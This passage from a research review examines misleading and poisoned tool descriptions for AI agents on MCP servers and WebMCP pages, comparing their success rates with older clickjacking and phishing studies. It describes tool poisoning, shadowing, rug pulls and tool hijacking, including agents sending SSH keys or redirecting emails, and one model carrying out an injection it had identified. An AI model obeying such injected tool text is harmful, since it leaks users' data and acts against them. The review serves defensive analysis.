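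The researchers tested simulated attacks and defenses on people they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They assigned participants at random to 27 groups and analyzed the results of 2,064. These are the results for each attack without a defense and with one of the defenses they tried:

| What the attack got people to do | No defense | With a browser defense |
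|---|---|---|
| Give a site access to their webcam | 31 of 72 | 3 of 72 |
| Give a site access to their Google account | 43 of 90 | 0 of 88 |
| Press a Like button during a fast clicking game | 83 of 84 | 45 of 71 |

The webcam result is the easiest to interpret because it had a proper comparison group. When the page contained the same permission box but no trick, 4 of 68 people allowed access, so the defense reduced the attack's success to roughly the rate expected from curiosity alone. When the researchers simply asked people to press the button, 6 of 73 did.

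The same game without any clickjacking got 83 of 84 people to press the Like button, so the headline success rate of 98 percent is little evidence of how well the trick works. Many players noticed the button and pressed it anyway, perhaps to finish sooner. The researchers tried to exclude these deliberate clicks in two ways. They counted only 1 of the 71 people with the defense as a victim of clickjacking when they used mouse movements, but 25 of the 38 who remained when they used a questionnaire afterwards. These estimates are too far apart to show how well the defense works.

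Hill (2012) wrote to the W3C's web application security group that the group had been discussing the research from the start, while drafting a standard for safer user interfaces that Huang was co-editing.

On the whole, rules that the browser enforced worked better than signs people had to notice. Missing padlocks stopped nobody in the bank study, and the passive phishing warning worked no better than no warning. The browser's checks on clicks stopped nearly everyone from giving away a webcam or an account by accident. Active warnings fall in between, since the browser interrupts people but still lets them decide. However, no experiment directly compared a padlock with a frame rule, and the defenses dealt with different attacks. Huang and colleagues designed both the attacks and the defenses in their tests, and a determined attacker would have tried to adapt.

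### Where the comparison with tools breaks down

A browser can enforce X-Frame-Options because it can tell which page is inside which frame, and the header specifies what the site allows. The check on clicks compares two pictures that the browser can produce itself. Browsers have no comparable rule for tool descriptions. To check that a tool only shows the cart total, as described, the browser would have to compare the description with the function's effects, including those on the site's server. It would also have to work out what the description means, which is hard even with an honest name like finalizeCart.

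Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who surrounds a genuine Like button with pictures from a charity. The button is fully visible and nobody has tampered with it. The visitor means to press it, but she believes she is supporting the charity when she is endorsing the attacker's site. The researchers call this social engineering and deliberately leave it outside the scope of their work. A false tool description belongs in the same category, because the agent makes the call it intended to make and is wrong only about what the call does.

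The frame rules also depend on an honest site to send them. In Microsoft's example, the shop and its customer are both victims, so the shop has good reason to forbid framing. But when the shop itself has mislabeled the tool, the deceiver would have to set the rule.

Third-party scripts are a better fit because the site's owner is honest and can have the browser enforce restrictions. Content Security Policy lets a site restrict which origins its scripts may come from, and WebMCP similarly bans tools from another origin's iframe by default. Both rules control only which origins are allowed. If the owner allows a script in order to count visitors, neither rule stops that script from registering a falsely described tool.

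The comparison with phishing has a different weakness. Phishing defenses check whether a site is really the bank or shop it appears to be, and the shop with the dishonest cart tool is. Its address is correct, its certificate is valid, and the shopper asked her agent to go there. The tool would still place the order even if every sign that participants in these studies overlooked were present and accurate.

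Browser makers might be able to keep a list of sites caught with false tool descriptions, much as they do for phishing sites. Those sites may be hard to catch, since some phishing sites already show inspectors a harmless page. Unlike blocking a fake bank, blocking a real shop over one bad tool could also disrupt thousands of legitimate orders, and the tool may have come from a script the owner knew nothing about.

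The success rates don't carry over to agents either. Much of the failure in these experiments came from inattention, such as not looking at the address bar or dismissing a box while typing. Software can compare a web address with the correct one character by character, which would have caught the fake bank that fooled 20 of 22 people. An agent can also read every word of a tool's description, but that helps little when the description is clear, plausible and false. When an agent asks its user to confirm a call, inattention can matter again, because the user may have clicked through dozens of similar warnings before.

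## Laboratory tests of poisoned tool descriptions on MCP servers

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 1, 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" and demonstrated the attack on Cursor, a popular programming tool with a built-in agent. The security company connected Cursor to its own MCP server, which offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the agent to read private files on the user's computer and pass their contents to the tool along with the numbers. The agent did so, and the files included the user's SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers.

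Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed only a simplified tool name, and even the expanded view left out the part of the input that contained the key. The user thought she was approving an addition and couldn't see the instructions the agent had read or the data it was about to send.

Invariant Labs also described two variants. In a "rug pull", a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. In "shadowing", one tool's description alters how the agent uses another. The researchers demonstrated shadowing by connecting Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to a malicious server with the addition tool. Text in the addition tool's description led the agent to send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent sent the emails with the trusted tool and showed the changed address only in that tool's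 input.

These demonstrations show that the attacks could work on one product in 2025, but not how often. The notice also promoted the company's own security software. Academic researchers have since measured success rates, mostly for descriptions that contain injected instructions.

### Injected instructions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is a test set built from 353 real tools on 45 working MCP servers. Each of its more than 1,300 cases added a poisoned tool to a server's genuine ones and gave the agent an ordinary request, such as creating a file. An attack succeeded if the agent followed the poisoned description's instructions by calling a genuine tool. The researchers assessed the model's tool calls, not any resulting damage.

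The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5 percent, and the highest was 72.8 percent, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models rarely recognized the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3 percent of cases. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the added text, but in 18.9 percent of failures the agent called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues count these calls as failures because they were testing for stealthy attacks. The success rate therefore excludes calls that a user would hardly consider safe, and it understates how often a poisoned description influenced the agent.

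More capable models were often more vulnerable. Qwen3-32B followed the injected instructions in 58.5 percent of cases with its reasoning mode on and 23.7 percent with it off, which the researchers attribute to better instruction-following. The most effective attacks changed one input of a tool call the user wanted, as in Invariant Labs' email example. These attacks succeeded 46.7 percent of the time on average, perhaps because the call still looks like what the user asked for.

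In all of these cases the agent was supposed to misuse a genuine tool without calling the poisoned one. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "implicit tool poisoning" for the variant in which the agent calls a different tool from the one the user needed. A monitor that watched only the poisoned tool would miss the attack, because the agent never calls that tool. Li and colleagues had a language model write and revise the poisoned descriptions, and compared them with the 548 MCPTox cases of this kind. The attack success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 48.2 to 84.2 percent. The rate changed much less for other models: it went from 66.0 to 66.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1, and from 4.3 to 7.4 percent for Qwen3-8B without reasoning.

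The starting figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo is puzzling because Wang and colleagues reported only 1.2 percent for the same model on this kind of case in their basic setting. The same attacks can evidently produce very different rates in different set-ups, so small gaps between models in these studies deserve little weight.

All of those models are now old. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models in July 2026 with 45 attack scenarios. They ran each model through 11 frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents, and through a direct connection to the model. The tools really ran, and the researchers planted a secret in the agent's files and set up a server to record anything the agent sent to the attacker. An attack succeeded if the agent made a call that served it, such as reading the planted file or sending a request to the attacker's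 address. The overall rate was 22.9 percent, but the models differed enormously:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The newest Claude models resisted these attacks far better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Mistral Large 3 was about twice as vulnerable as its predecessor, so a newer model is not always safer. The choice of framework mattered less. Nine of the 12 configurations had overall success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 percent, and none of the frameworks deliberately checked tool descriptions.

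Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten tests, but in four of them it identified the text as a prompt injection and still carried out the instruction.

The planted secret reached the recording server in only 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks. The rest were not necessarily harmless, because in about half of the successes the agent sent its data to a tool on the malicious server that only simulated forwarding it, so the data could not reach the recording server. A more serious limitation is that every model faced the same scenarios, which the researchers had derived from published techniques. Some models may have learned to recognize those attacks in training and might do worse against new ones.

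In *COPEX*, Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) report a much higher average of 64.4 percent for nine models. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 67.5 percent in their tests, against 12.4 percent in Shaikh and Montaruli's. Much of the difference is probably because their 25 types of attack include some that no model could resist, such as redirecting its connection to another server. For 15 of the types, a language model decided whether the attack had succeeded, and a second model agreed with its verdicts 84.2 percent of the time.

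Their results for single types of attack are more useful here. Invariant Labs' email attack is closer to what Birhan and colleagues call "parameter poisoning", in which a description redirects or alters the user's inputs, than to what they call "tool shadowing", in which a server registers tools to shadow legitimate ones. Parameter poisoning succeeded 43.0 percent of the time. The 0.7 percent success rate for tool shadowing therefore does not necessarily contradict Invariant Labs' findings.

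### Exaggerated merits

Other researchers have tested descriptions that oversell a tool. They give the agent several tools that could do the same job and record which one it picks. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) added a sentence to one tool's description that praised the tool and urged agents to use it. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B then used it more than seven times as often as an identical tool with the original description.

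*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with six models and ten tasks, such as fetching a weather forecast. Each task had five suitable tools and 100 user requests. With the original descriptions, a tool received about 20 percent of the calls on average. The researchers then had a language model repeatedly rewrite one tool's name and description, using its share of the calls as feedback. The best versions received 81.6 percent of calls from DeepSeek's model but 34.0 percent from Llama 3.1.

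A fixed passage of praise worked even better on some models, winning 89 percent of Grok 3 Mini's calls. When the researchers had the model restate every description in neutral language first, that share fell to 22.7 percent, close to chance, so the praise must have accounted for most of the effect. The restatement helped less against the automatically rewritten versions, which still won 48.6 percent of DeepSeek's calls.

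These studies measure a different harm from the earlier ones, because the tool the agent chooses may work well, and then the main victims are its competitors. The line between praise and false description is also unclear, since the claim that a weather tool is the "best" is hard to disprove. Some passages went beyond exaggeration and told the agent to prefer the tool, which is an injected instruction.

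*MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included claims that were more plainly false. The paper covers 31 types of attack and concludes that agents show "blind obedience" to tool descriptions. In the experiment behind this conclusion, the researchers tested misleading descriptions against ordinary tools, trying each combination ten times. The most effective tactic was falsely calling the original tool obsolete, which worked in eight to ten of the ten tries, depending on the tool. Claiming to be the best option worked in five to nine.

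Ten tries are enough to show that agents can fall for such claims, but too few to rank the claims reliably. The word "blind" is also a little unfair, since an agent that ignores a notice that a tool is obsolete would make mistakes on honest servers.

*Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) studies an attack closer to the cart tool that secretly places an order, in which a tool does its advertised job and also does something harmful. The researchers used a language model to write descriptions that would attract calls while reading like ordinary documentation. Agents chose the malicious tool over genuine ones in 83.23 percent of tests on average, and in 92.13 percent for GPT-5, which had played no part in developing the descriptions.

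Dai and colleagues also showed tool descriptions to people, who found these the least suspicious of the malicious ones. Invariant Labs had recommended making tool descriptions clearly visible to users, which should help against text that orders an agent to read private files, but probably not against text that looks normal. However, Dai and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent selected the tool, and they assumed the harmful effect.

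### Ordinary descriptions of the wrong tool

Very few experiments test a tool description that is false, like the cart tool's, but contains no instructions or boasts. Those that do leave out important parts of the problem.

In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) tested descriptions that misrepresented who provided a tool. They connected an agent to a legitimate server and an attacker's server, then gave it requests meant for the legitimate one. The attacker's tool had either the same name as the genuine tool or an unrelated one. Its description was copied, unrelated or more authoritative-sounding, and its input schema either suited the task or didn't. The researchers tested all twelve combinations on five models.

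The attack worked best when the tool's name, description and schema all matched the request. In those cases, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 often called the attacker's tool without comment, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often asked the user which tool she meant. Asking is better, because two tools with the same metadata give the agent no basis for choosing. But the user can only answer if she knows which company runs each tool. Anbiaee and colleagues conclude that the agent's software should tie each tool to a verified provider. This would help against impostors, but not against a shop that misdescribes its own tool.

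Birhan and colleagues tested tools whose schemas didn't match their implementations. These attacks succeeded 57.8 percent of the time on average, from never for Qwen-2.5 to every time for Gemini 3.1 and GPT-4.1. But when a separate model screened only the user's request, before the agent started, success fell to zero for all four models in that trial, so the requests themselves must have looked suspicious. A request to see a cart total would not, so the 57.8 percent average can't be used as the success rate for the cart tool.

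Guo and colleagues describe a tool that is presented as supplying live stock prices but has no connection to any database. The agent relies on this description and passes on invented figures. The example illustrates a category of attack that succeeded in seven of ten runs. The tool's description is literally false, but the harm is a wrong answer rather than an action the user didn't request.

A few months before Dai and colleagues' study, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) observed in *MalTool* that research on malicious tools had focused on the tools' names and descriptions and largely neglected their code. They produced thousands of tools with harmful code, including 5,727 real tools to which they added harmful behavior. They used these to test software that detects malicious tools, but did not measure how agents behave when calling one.

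An agent will presumably call a falsely described cart tool if no other tool fits the request, but these studies don't show how often an untrue readOnlyHint leads agents to skip a confirmation. Shaikh and Montaruli put injected instructions in annotations, rather than untrue labels, and these worked in 24.3 percent of tests. The studies also don't show whether an agent would notice an order number in a result that should contain only a total, or tell the user about it.

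An experiment on these questions would need an honest version of each tool for comparison. Otherwise the researchers would count an agent's ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a name like finalizeCart, as successful deceptions.

### Changes after approval

A user may approve a tool when its description is true and use it for months before the server changes it, an attack known as a rug pull. Birhan and colleagues tested two such changes. When a tool began to behave differently after the agent had come to trust it, the attack succeeded 56.3 percent of the time on average. When the server changed its list of tools after the session had started, the figure was 76.3 percent. Guo and colleagues' version of the attack worked in eight of ten tries.

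Invariant Labs recommended that the agent's software keep a fingerprint of each approved description, a short code computed from the text, and check it before using the tool. Any edit to the description would change the fingerprint. Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that compared descriptions in this way. The check would miss a server that changes a tool's function but not its description, because the fingerprint would still match. For example, the cart tool might show totals for a year and then start placing orders.

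Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of the problems they found to four organizations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that the agent's software should protect against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, which makes one of the most widely used frameworks, said that its library should pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted, and that an attacker would already have to control one.

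Each of these answers makes sense for its component, but together they leave most of the defense against poisoned descriptions to the model and whoever reviews the calls. In Cursor's case, the reviewer was a user looking at a dialog that hid the relevant input.

### What carries over to websites

Websites share the basic weakness, but the success rates from these tests apply to them less directly. The rates measure what happens once a malicious server is connected, not how often people connect one. Because WebMCP has no installation step, the same success rate could affect many more people on the web.

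A page's tools, however, last only as long as the visit and have less access. Many of the MCP experiments involved private files on the user's computer, which a page's tool cannot read by itself. Such a tool could cause the kind of damage that Invariant Labs demonstrated only if the agent already had private information or had another, more powerful tool available.

Shadowing and implicit poisoning depend on that second tool. A browser agent might compare prices in two tabs, or use a shop's tools together with an email server that the user has connected through MCP. If the agent's software gives the model all the tool descriptions at once, one site's text could alter how the agent uses another site's tools or the user's email. Browsers keep code from different origins apart, but that doesn't separate the sites' tool descriptions in the model's input. An agent given only one page's tools at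 a time would be less exposed, although text from an earlier page might still be in the conversation.

A single page can also contain both the poisoned tool and the tool it targets. If a shop loads an advertising company's script, the script can register a harmless-looking tool whose description changes how the agent fills in the shop's own checkout tool. Both tools have the same origin, so a rule that separated sites would not help. The MCPTox results probably apply most directly here, because the test cases were similar, with a poisoned tool among genuine ones.

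The selection studies are less relevant to an ordinary shopping trip. Sneh and colleagues gave agents five equivalent tools, but a shop usually has only one tool for showing the cart. Praise in a tool's description has little effect when the agent has no alternative. It could matter more if an agent compared tools from several shops, or if a script registered a second cart tool beside the real one. Anbiaee and colleagues' experiment resembles the case with two cart tools, except that their tools came from different servers.

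Changes after approval are harder to define on the web, where nobody approves individual tools. An MCP client can compare a tool's current description with the one the user accepted, but an agent visiting a shop for the first time has no earlier version. It could check for changes during the visit. However, honest pages also change their tools, as Shopify's do at checkout, and an agent that raised an alarm at every change would interrupt many legitimate purchases.

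Better models may not prevent attacks that change which tools are present. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* reports that these attacks were almost as effective against newer models as against older ones, although the newer models were better at resisting some misleading descriptions.

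## Laboratory tests of misleading tools on web pages

Researchers have run far fewer experiments with tools on web pages than with tools on MCP servers. The most detailed study is *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, which Lee, Chang, Yu and Yeh published in June 2026. They put a hostile third-party script on an otherwise honest page and measured how often it got an AI agent to hand over data.

The script acted while the agent was working on a task. It could register its own tools, and in some tests it also interfered with the site's tools. The researchers ran four tasks with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their examples come from office work, such as preparing a financial report and emailing it. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and sent it data. The researchers also recorded whether the agent finished the user's task.

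They divided the attacks into two families. "Tool hijacking" changes which tools the agent can find, for instance by putting a malicious tool in the place of a genuine one. "Tool framing" leaves the genuine tools alone and adds another, with metadata that make it look like a normal part of the job. The table shows how often the five main attacks succeeded and, in the last column, how many tasks the agents completed:

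| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking: withdraw a genuine tool and substitute another | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
| Hijacking: take a genuine tool's name first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Framing: misleading description | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| Framing: very long description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
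| Misleading description plus an untrue readOnlyHint | 78% | 35% | 70% | 61% | 85% |

### Finished tasks and leaked data

Replacing a genuine tool with a misleading one almost always worked, because the agent looked for the tool it needed and found one under the right name. But agents then completed fewer than one task in five, and users will probably ask what happened when a task isn't completed.

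On average, the misleading description caused a data leak in 59 percent of runs, and agents completed the task in 81 percent of the same runs. At least 40 percent of runs must therefore have had both outcomes. For the attack that added an untrue readOnlyHint, the minimum is 46 percent. In these runs, the agent did what the user asked but also gave the attacker data she had never meant to share.

The misleading description seems to have had little effect that the user could see. The completion rate was 81 percent, the same as in another of the June tests, where the script added a tool that no model ever called. Agents therefore seem to leave some tasks unfinished even when they don't call the added tool. The same team measured a proper baseline in August. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents finished 61 of 80 tasks with no attack and 66 of 80 under one.

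The June study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether users would notice the extra call. If an app listed every tool call, a user who read the list and knew which tools the task needed might notice the attack. But people in the phishing experiments missed clearly visible warning signs, and users have no reason to look for any once the task is finished.

The low completion rate for replaced tools doesn't mean that failed tasks would reliably give this attack away. The researchers attribute the rate to how they built their test tools rather than to the type of attack, and they expect that a real attacker could leave many more tasks looking complete. The difference between 18 and 81 percent is therefore partly a product of the experiment. The finding that data can leak while the task goes well should hold up better, because some runs of every attack in the table must have ended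 that way.

An agent can also call a misleading tool without leaking data to the attacker. Under two simple defenses the researchers tried, agents still called the bad tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker.

### Which models fell for what

GPT-5.4 was about twice as likely as Claude Opus 4.6 to act on the misleading description. The percentages are consistent with 40 runs per model and attack, and with that many runs the gap is too large to be due to chance.

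However, the models' order of vulnerability changes from attack to attack, so choosing the safest one requires knowing which attack to expect. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most vulnerable of the three to the very long description, at 72 percent, but the least vulnerable to a tool whose name merely sounded useful, at 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 never fell for the long description but fell for the useful-sounding name half the time.

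The researchers also tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared their average with that of the three newer ones. By that measure, the misleading description became less effective, falling from 74 to 59 percent, while the very long description stayed at 36. But Gemini is in only one of the two averages, which distorts the comparison. The picture changes if each company's older model is set beside its newer one:

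| Attack | GPT-4o, then GPT-5.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Either form of hijacking | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 100% |
| Misleading description | 72%, then 78% | 75%, then 38% |
| Very long description | 72%, then 35% | 0%, then 0% |
| Useful-sounding name | 75%, then 55% | 30%, then 50% |

OpenAI's newer model was no better than its older one at resisting the misleading description, so the whole improvement came from Anthropic's. The average for very long descriptions didn't change because Gemini's 72 percent offset a large improvement at OpenAI. For the useful-sounding name, OpenAI's rate fell by 20 points and Anthropic's rose by 20, so the average fell from 52 to 39 percent only because Gemini was added. Sonnet and Opus are also different lines of Claude models, so even Anthropic's two models differ in more than age.

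Hijacking is the exception, with no improvement at either company. Better reading doesn't help when a malicious tool has taken a genuine tool's name and place, because nothing in the text looks wrong.

It is less certain how current agents would respond to misleading descriptions. All three models tested in June now have successors, and Shaikh and Montaruli found very large differences between models in their July tests on MCP servers. A current agent facing a misleading tool on a web page might not do as badly as GPT-5.4 did in June, or as well as Claude Fable 5 did in July.

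### False descriptions without a push

The 59 percent rate is for an attack the researchers call "description injection", not for false descriptions in general. In their example, which comes from a related test, the description contains a made-up step in the company's workflow and an instruction about when the agent should take it. It is therefore both a false description and an injected instruction, like the made-up compulsory step before checkout.

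Some of the five smaller tests come closer to testing a description that is merely false. In one, the script added a tool with a plain name and a dull description that mentioned processing data but left out the tool's purpose, which was to collect data for the attacker. No model called the tool in any run. In another, the metadata described the tool as a cautious check that changed nothing, which worked in 6 percent of runs.

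These low rates make sense because the agent already had the tools it needed, and an ordinary description gave it no reason to use another. A false description seems to do little to make an agent use a tool it doesn't need. In contrast, the agent can't answer the shopper's question without the cart tool that secretly places an order.

The remaining small tests are harder to interpret. A tool labelled as an official requirement succeeded in 17 percent of runs. The useful-sounding name averaged 39 percent, but the researchers first say that the tool's description warned about skipping the step, and then that the test used no misleading description and relied on the name alone. The paper's text describes another test, with a rate of 13 percent, as a false claim about prerequisites, while its results table lists the test as a misleading title.

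The discrepancy matters because the researchers generalize from the tool that no agent called. They conclude that a framing attack needs both a misleading name and a misleading description. If the 39 percent result came from a misleading name alone, it contradicts this conclusion.

### The field-by-field test

To find out which parts of the metadata sway an agent, the researchers kept one task and one malicious function and changed the metadata a field at a time. The description invented a workflow step, the readOnlyHint was untrue, and the input schema encouraged the agent to include sensitive information. These were the attack success rates:

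| Misleading fields | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Description | 100% | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| readOnlyHint | 60% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Input schema | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Description and readOnlyHint | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Description and input schema | 100% | 0% | 80% | 60% |

The 87 percent result for readOnlyHint seems to show that a single false label is nearly enough to make an agent hand over data, even when nothing in the description is misleading. The researchers call the label an effective channel of influence on its own.

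However, the first row is not a fair baseline because its tool had a neutral name, while the tool in all the other rows had a name that suggested routine company record-keeping. The researchers acknowledge the difference and report that the record-keeping name could attract calls even with a neutral description. So the jump from 0 to 87 percent combines the effects of the label and the name. Separating them would take one more row, with the record-keeping name and no misleading fields.

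The input schema row can partly stand in for the missing one, because it has the same name without the misleading description or the untrue label. How well this works depends on the model:

- **GPT-5.4** never called the tool in that row, so the name by itself was apparently not enough. The schema text doesn't seem to have put the model off, because it still called the tool every time when the description was misleading too. The description therefore had a real effect on GPT-5.4. The untrue label probably had one as well, but the evidence is thinner.
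- **Claude Opus 4.6** called the tool every time in the three rows without the schema text and never in the two rows with it. Perhaps the name was enough to attract Claude and the schema text made it suspicious. In that case, neither the description nor the label need have contributed anything.
- **Gemini 2.5 Flash** called the tool in at least 80 percent of runs in every row that used the record-keeping name. The name could account for all of that.

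Claude's results also conflict with the researchers' view that it largely ignored the schema. Adding the schema text to the misleading description lowered its rate from 100 percent to zero.

Each cell may also contain very few runs. Every rate for a single model is a multiple of 20 percent, as it would be with five runs. If there were five, GPT-5.4 made the call in three of them with the untrue label and in none of them in the schema row. A difference that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in six.

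Another reason for doubt is that the cautious check that worked in only 6 percent of runs also relied on a false readOnlyHint. It never worked on Gemini and worked on Claude in 8 percent of runs, compared with 100 percent for both in the field test. The two tests used different tool names and descriptions, and the 6 percent is an average over four tasks rather than the result of one. The researchers attribute the difference to the strength of the attack's signal, but that doesn't explain why the same label would be so much stronger in one test than in the other.

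In a third comparison, from the main experiment, adding an untrue readOnlyHint to the misleading description raised the average across four tasks from 59 to 61 percent. GPT-5.4's result did not change, Claude's fell slightly and Gemini's rose somewhat. On these tasks, the label added almost nothing to the effect of the description.

The tests still show that misleading descriptions can change what an agent does, at least for GPT-5.4. Names matter too, as Lee and colleagues confirmed in August when they found that names suited to the task attracted calls by themselves. A false readOnlyHint may sometimes help attract an agent to a tool, but the 87 percent figure cannot be used to estimate how often.

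None of these tests measured whether an untrue readOnlyHint leads an agent or browser to skip a confirmation. The June researchers measured whether the label made agents choose a tool and send it data, and their tests had no users who could be asked to confirm a call. Even if an untrue label attracted no extra calls, it could still do harm by removing the confirmation before a call the agent would have made anyway.

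### Simulated and real browsers

The June study used a software stand-in for the WebMCP interface, so its results may not hold in real browsers, depending on how each one implements it.

Hijacking probably depends most on those details, because the browser determines whether one script can displace another's tool, and a browser maker could change that. Framing depends more on how the model reads the metadata. The model would presumably respond in much the same way if another browser passed on the same text, unless that browser also showed the agent which script had registered the tool.

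In August, Lee and colleagues again used a stand-in, and the attacker was again a script on an honest page. In 69 of 80 runs without defenses (86 percent), instructions injected into a tool's description led the agent to send data to the attacker. This is well above the 59 percent from June, but the tests differed, so the increase doesn't show that agents got worse.

Researchers can now repeat the work on the built-in interface, since Chrome's origin trial is open. Chrome for Developers (2026) also describes a browser extension that lets a developer type a request and see whether a model calls the page's tools as expected. It uses Gemini 3.6 Flash by default, and developers can adapt it to other companies' models. Google offers the extension for checking honest tools, but researchers could also use it to see how an agent responds to a false description in a real browser.

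Four tasks are also a small sample, and the three models' responses varied so much between attacks that a fifth task might have changed the averages noticeably. Larger collections of test pages exist for other kinds of deception. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (October 2026), a study of misleading page elements such as advertisements and embedded services, placed attacks on 1,091 real web pages, captured with their third-party content, and released them for others to use.

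The October study divides attacks much as the June study does. An attacker either targets an element that belongs to someone else or offers its own element as bait. But the attacker in the October study may be much weaker, with no code on the page and control over only a promotional note that an honest company's script passes along. Similarly, if an honest script built its tool descriptions partly from text supplied by advertisers, an advertiser could make a description false without running any code on the site.

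### When the shop is the attacker

In all of these studies the site's owner is honest. The October researchers state that they trust whatever the site's own responses and scripts deliver. Neither their experiment nor the June one covers a shop that misdescribes its own tools.

The June results still offer some guidance about a dishonest shop. In the framing attacks, the script had to persuade an agent to make a call that the task didn't require. The shop with the false cart tool doesn't have to do this, because the shopper has asked for her total and only one tool provides it. Its attack is more like the one in which the script replaced a genuine tool, since in both cases the agent looks for a tool, finds one that seems right and calls it. The hijacking rates of 94 to 100 percent are therefore probably a better guide to how often an agent would call the cart tool than the 59 percent for misleading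 descriptions, and certainly better than the 6 percent for the cautious check. This is an inference from a different attack, though.

An experiment on dishonest site owners would need a different definition of success. An agent that sends a customer's address to a stranger's script has leaked it, but a shop usually needs the address to deliver the order. The experiment would have to count something else, such as orders that nobody requested or the disclosure of personal details that the task didn't need, like the answer to the question about pregnancy in Huang's dress search.

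In November 2026, Daniel Balcarek, a developer who posts as gramli, ran a small trial using a mock electronics shop, which he describes in *WebMCP Attack Lab*. The shop offers agents ten tools for searching the catalog, managing the cart and placing orders. The trial tests whether an agent keeps to the user's strict budget when the tool descriptions are written to persuade it to spend more. At checkout, the agent can spend extra on delivery options, insurance and extended warranties.

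The budget is a good choice because it is easy to check whether an order exceeds it. The optional extras are realistic, since honest shops also recommend warranties. A tool description that recommends one is ordinary salesmanship. It becomes false if it says that the warranty is compulsory when it isn't, and it becomes an injected instruction if it tells the agent to disregard the user's limit.

This is one developer's project with one invented shop, so it can show whether a particular trick is possible but not how common or reliable such tricks are. An agent with a budget can also check the order against it, as long as the shop reports its prices truthfully. In the cart tool example, the shopper only wanted to see her total and gave her agent no spending limit to check against.

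The closest academic work tests agents on deceptive page elements instead of tools. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (June 2026) puts agents in online shops with four kinds of trap. The first two are a pop-up and a banner that appear while the agent browses, and clicking either one immediately ends the run. In the third, the shop adds a donation of 20 percent of the item's price to the cart by default. In the fourth, the price rises by 20 percent.

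An agent can miss the price trap even though the shop displays both the lower price and the final one. At each step the agent receives a simplified text version of the current page, the page's address, the open tabs and a list of its own last ten actions. It doesn't automatically receive the earlier page with the lower price, so an agent that didn't note that price might have nothing to compare the final one with.

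If the agent uses a tool, the shop might never display the higher price. WebMCP's developers and reviewers disagreed about whether this makes agents easier to cheat, and separate experiments on tools and page elements can't settle the question. A direct test would use the same shop, hidden charge and agent throughout, with the charge behind a button in half the runs and behind a tool in the other half.

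## Audits of deployed tools and recorded incidents

Laboratory tests show how agents respond to misleading tools. To find out how common such tools are, researchers have audited published tools, mostly by comparing each tool's description with its code.

The auditor lists what the metadata claim, lists what the code can do, and looks for differences. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, express the test as a formula. A tool is inconsistent if

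Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual), or Ψ(actual) ⊄ Ψ(claimed).

Φ stands for the tool's function and Ψ for its other effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. Any difference between the described and actual function counts, whether the description claims too much or too little. Other effects count only if they are undeclared, so a tool that warns of an effect it doesn't have still passes that part of the test.

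Suppose a server offers an invented tool called find_parcel. Its description promises to report where a parcel is, whichever company is carrying it, and its author has annotated it as read-only. An audit might produce this list:

| What the metadata claim | What the code does | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reports where a parcel is | Looks up the tracking number and returns a location | Match |
| Works with any carrier | Works with one carrier | Claimed but missing |
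| Changes nothing | Signs the user up for text-message alerts | Undeclared effect |
| Nothing about other companies | Sends the tracking number to an analytics firm | Undeclared effect |
| Nothing about keeping records | Saves the search in the user's own history | Depends on the auditor |

Whether the search history counts as an inconsistency is a matter of judgment. Shi and colleagues begin with a similar example, a weather tool that saves the cities people ask about and reports each query to an analytics service. They classify it as inconsistent, though they accept that the developer may have meant well. An auditor who didn't count such cases would report a lower rate of inconsistency for the same tools.

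### Earlier audits of phone apps

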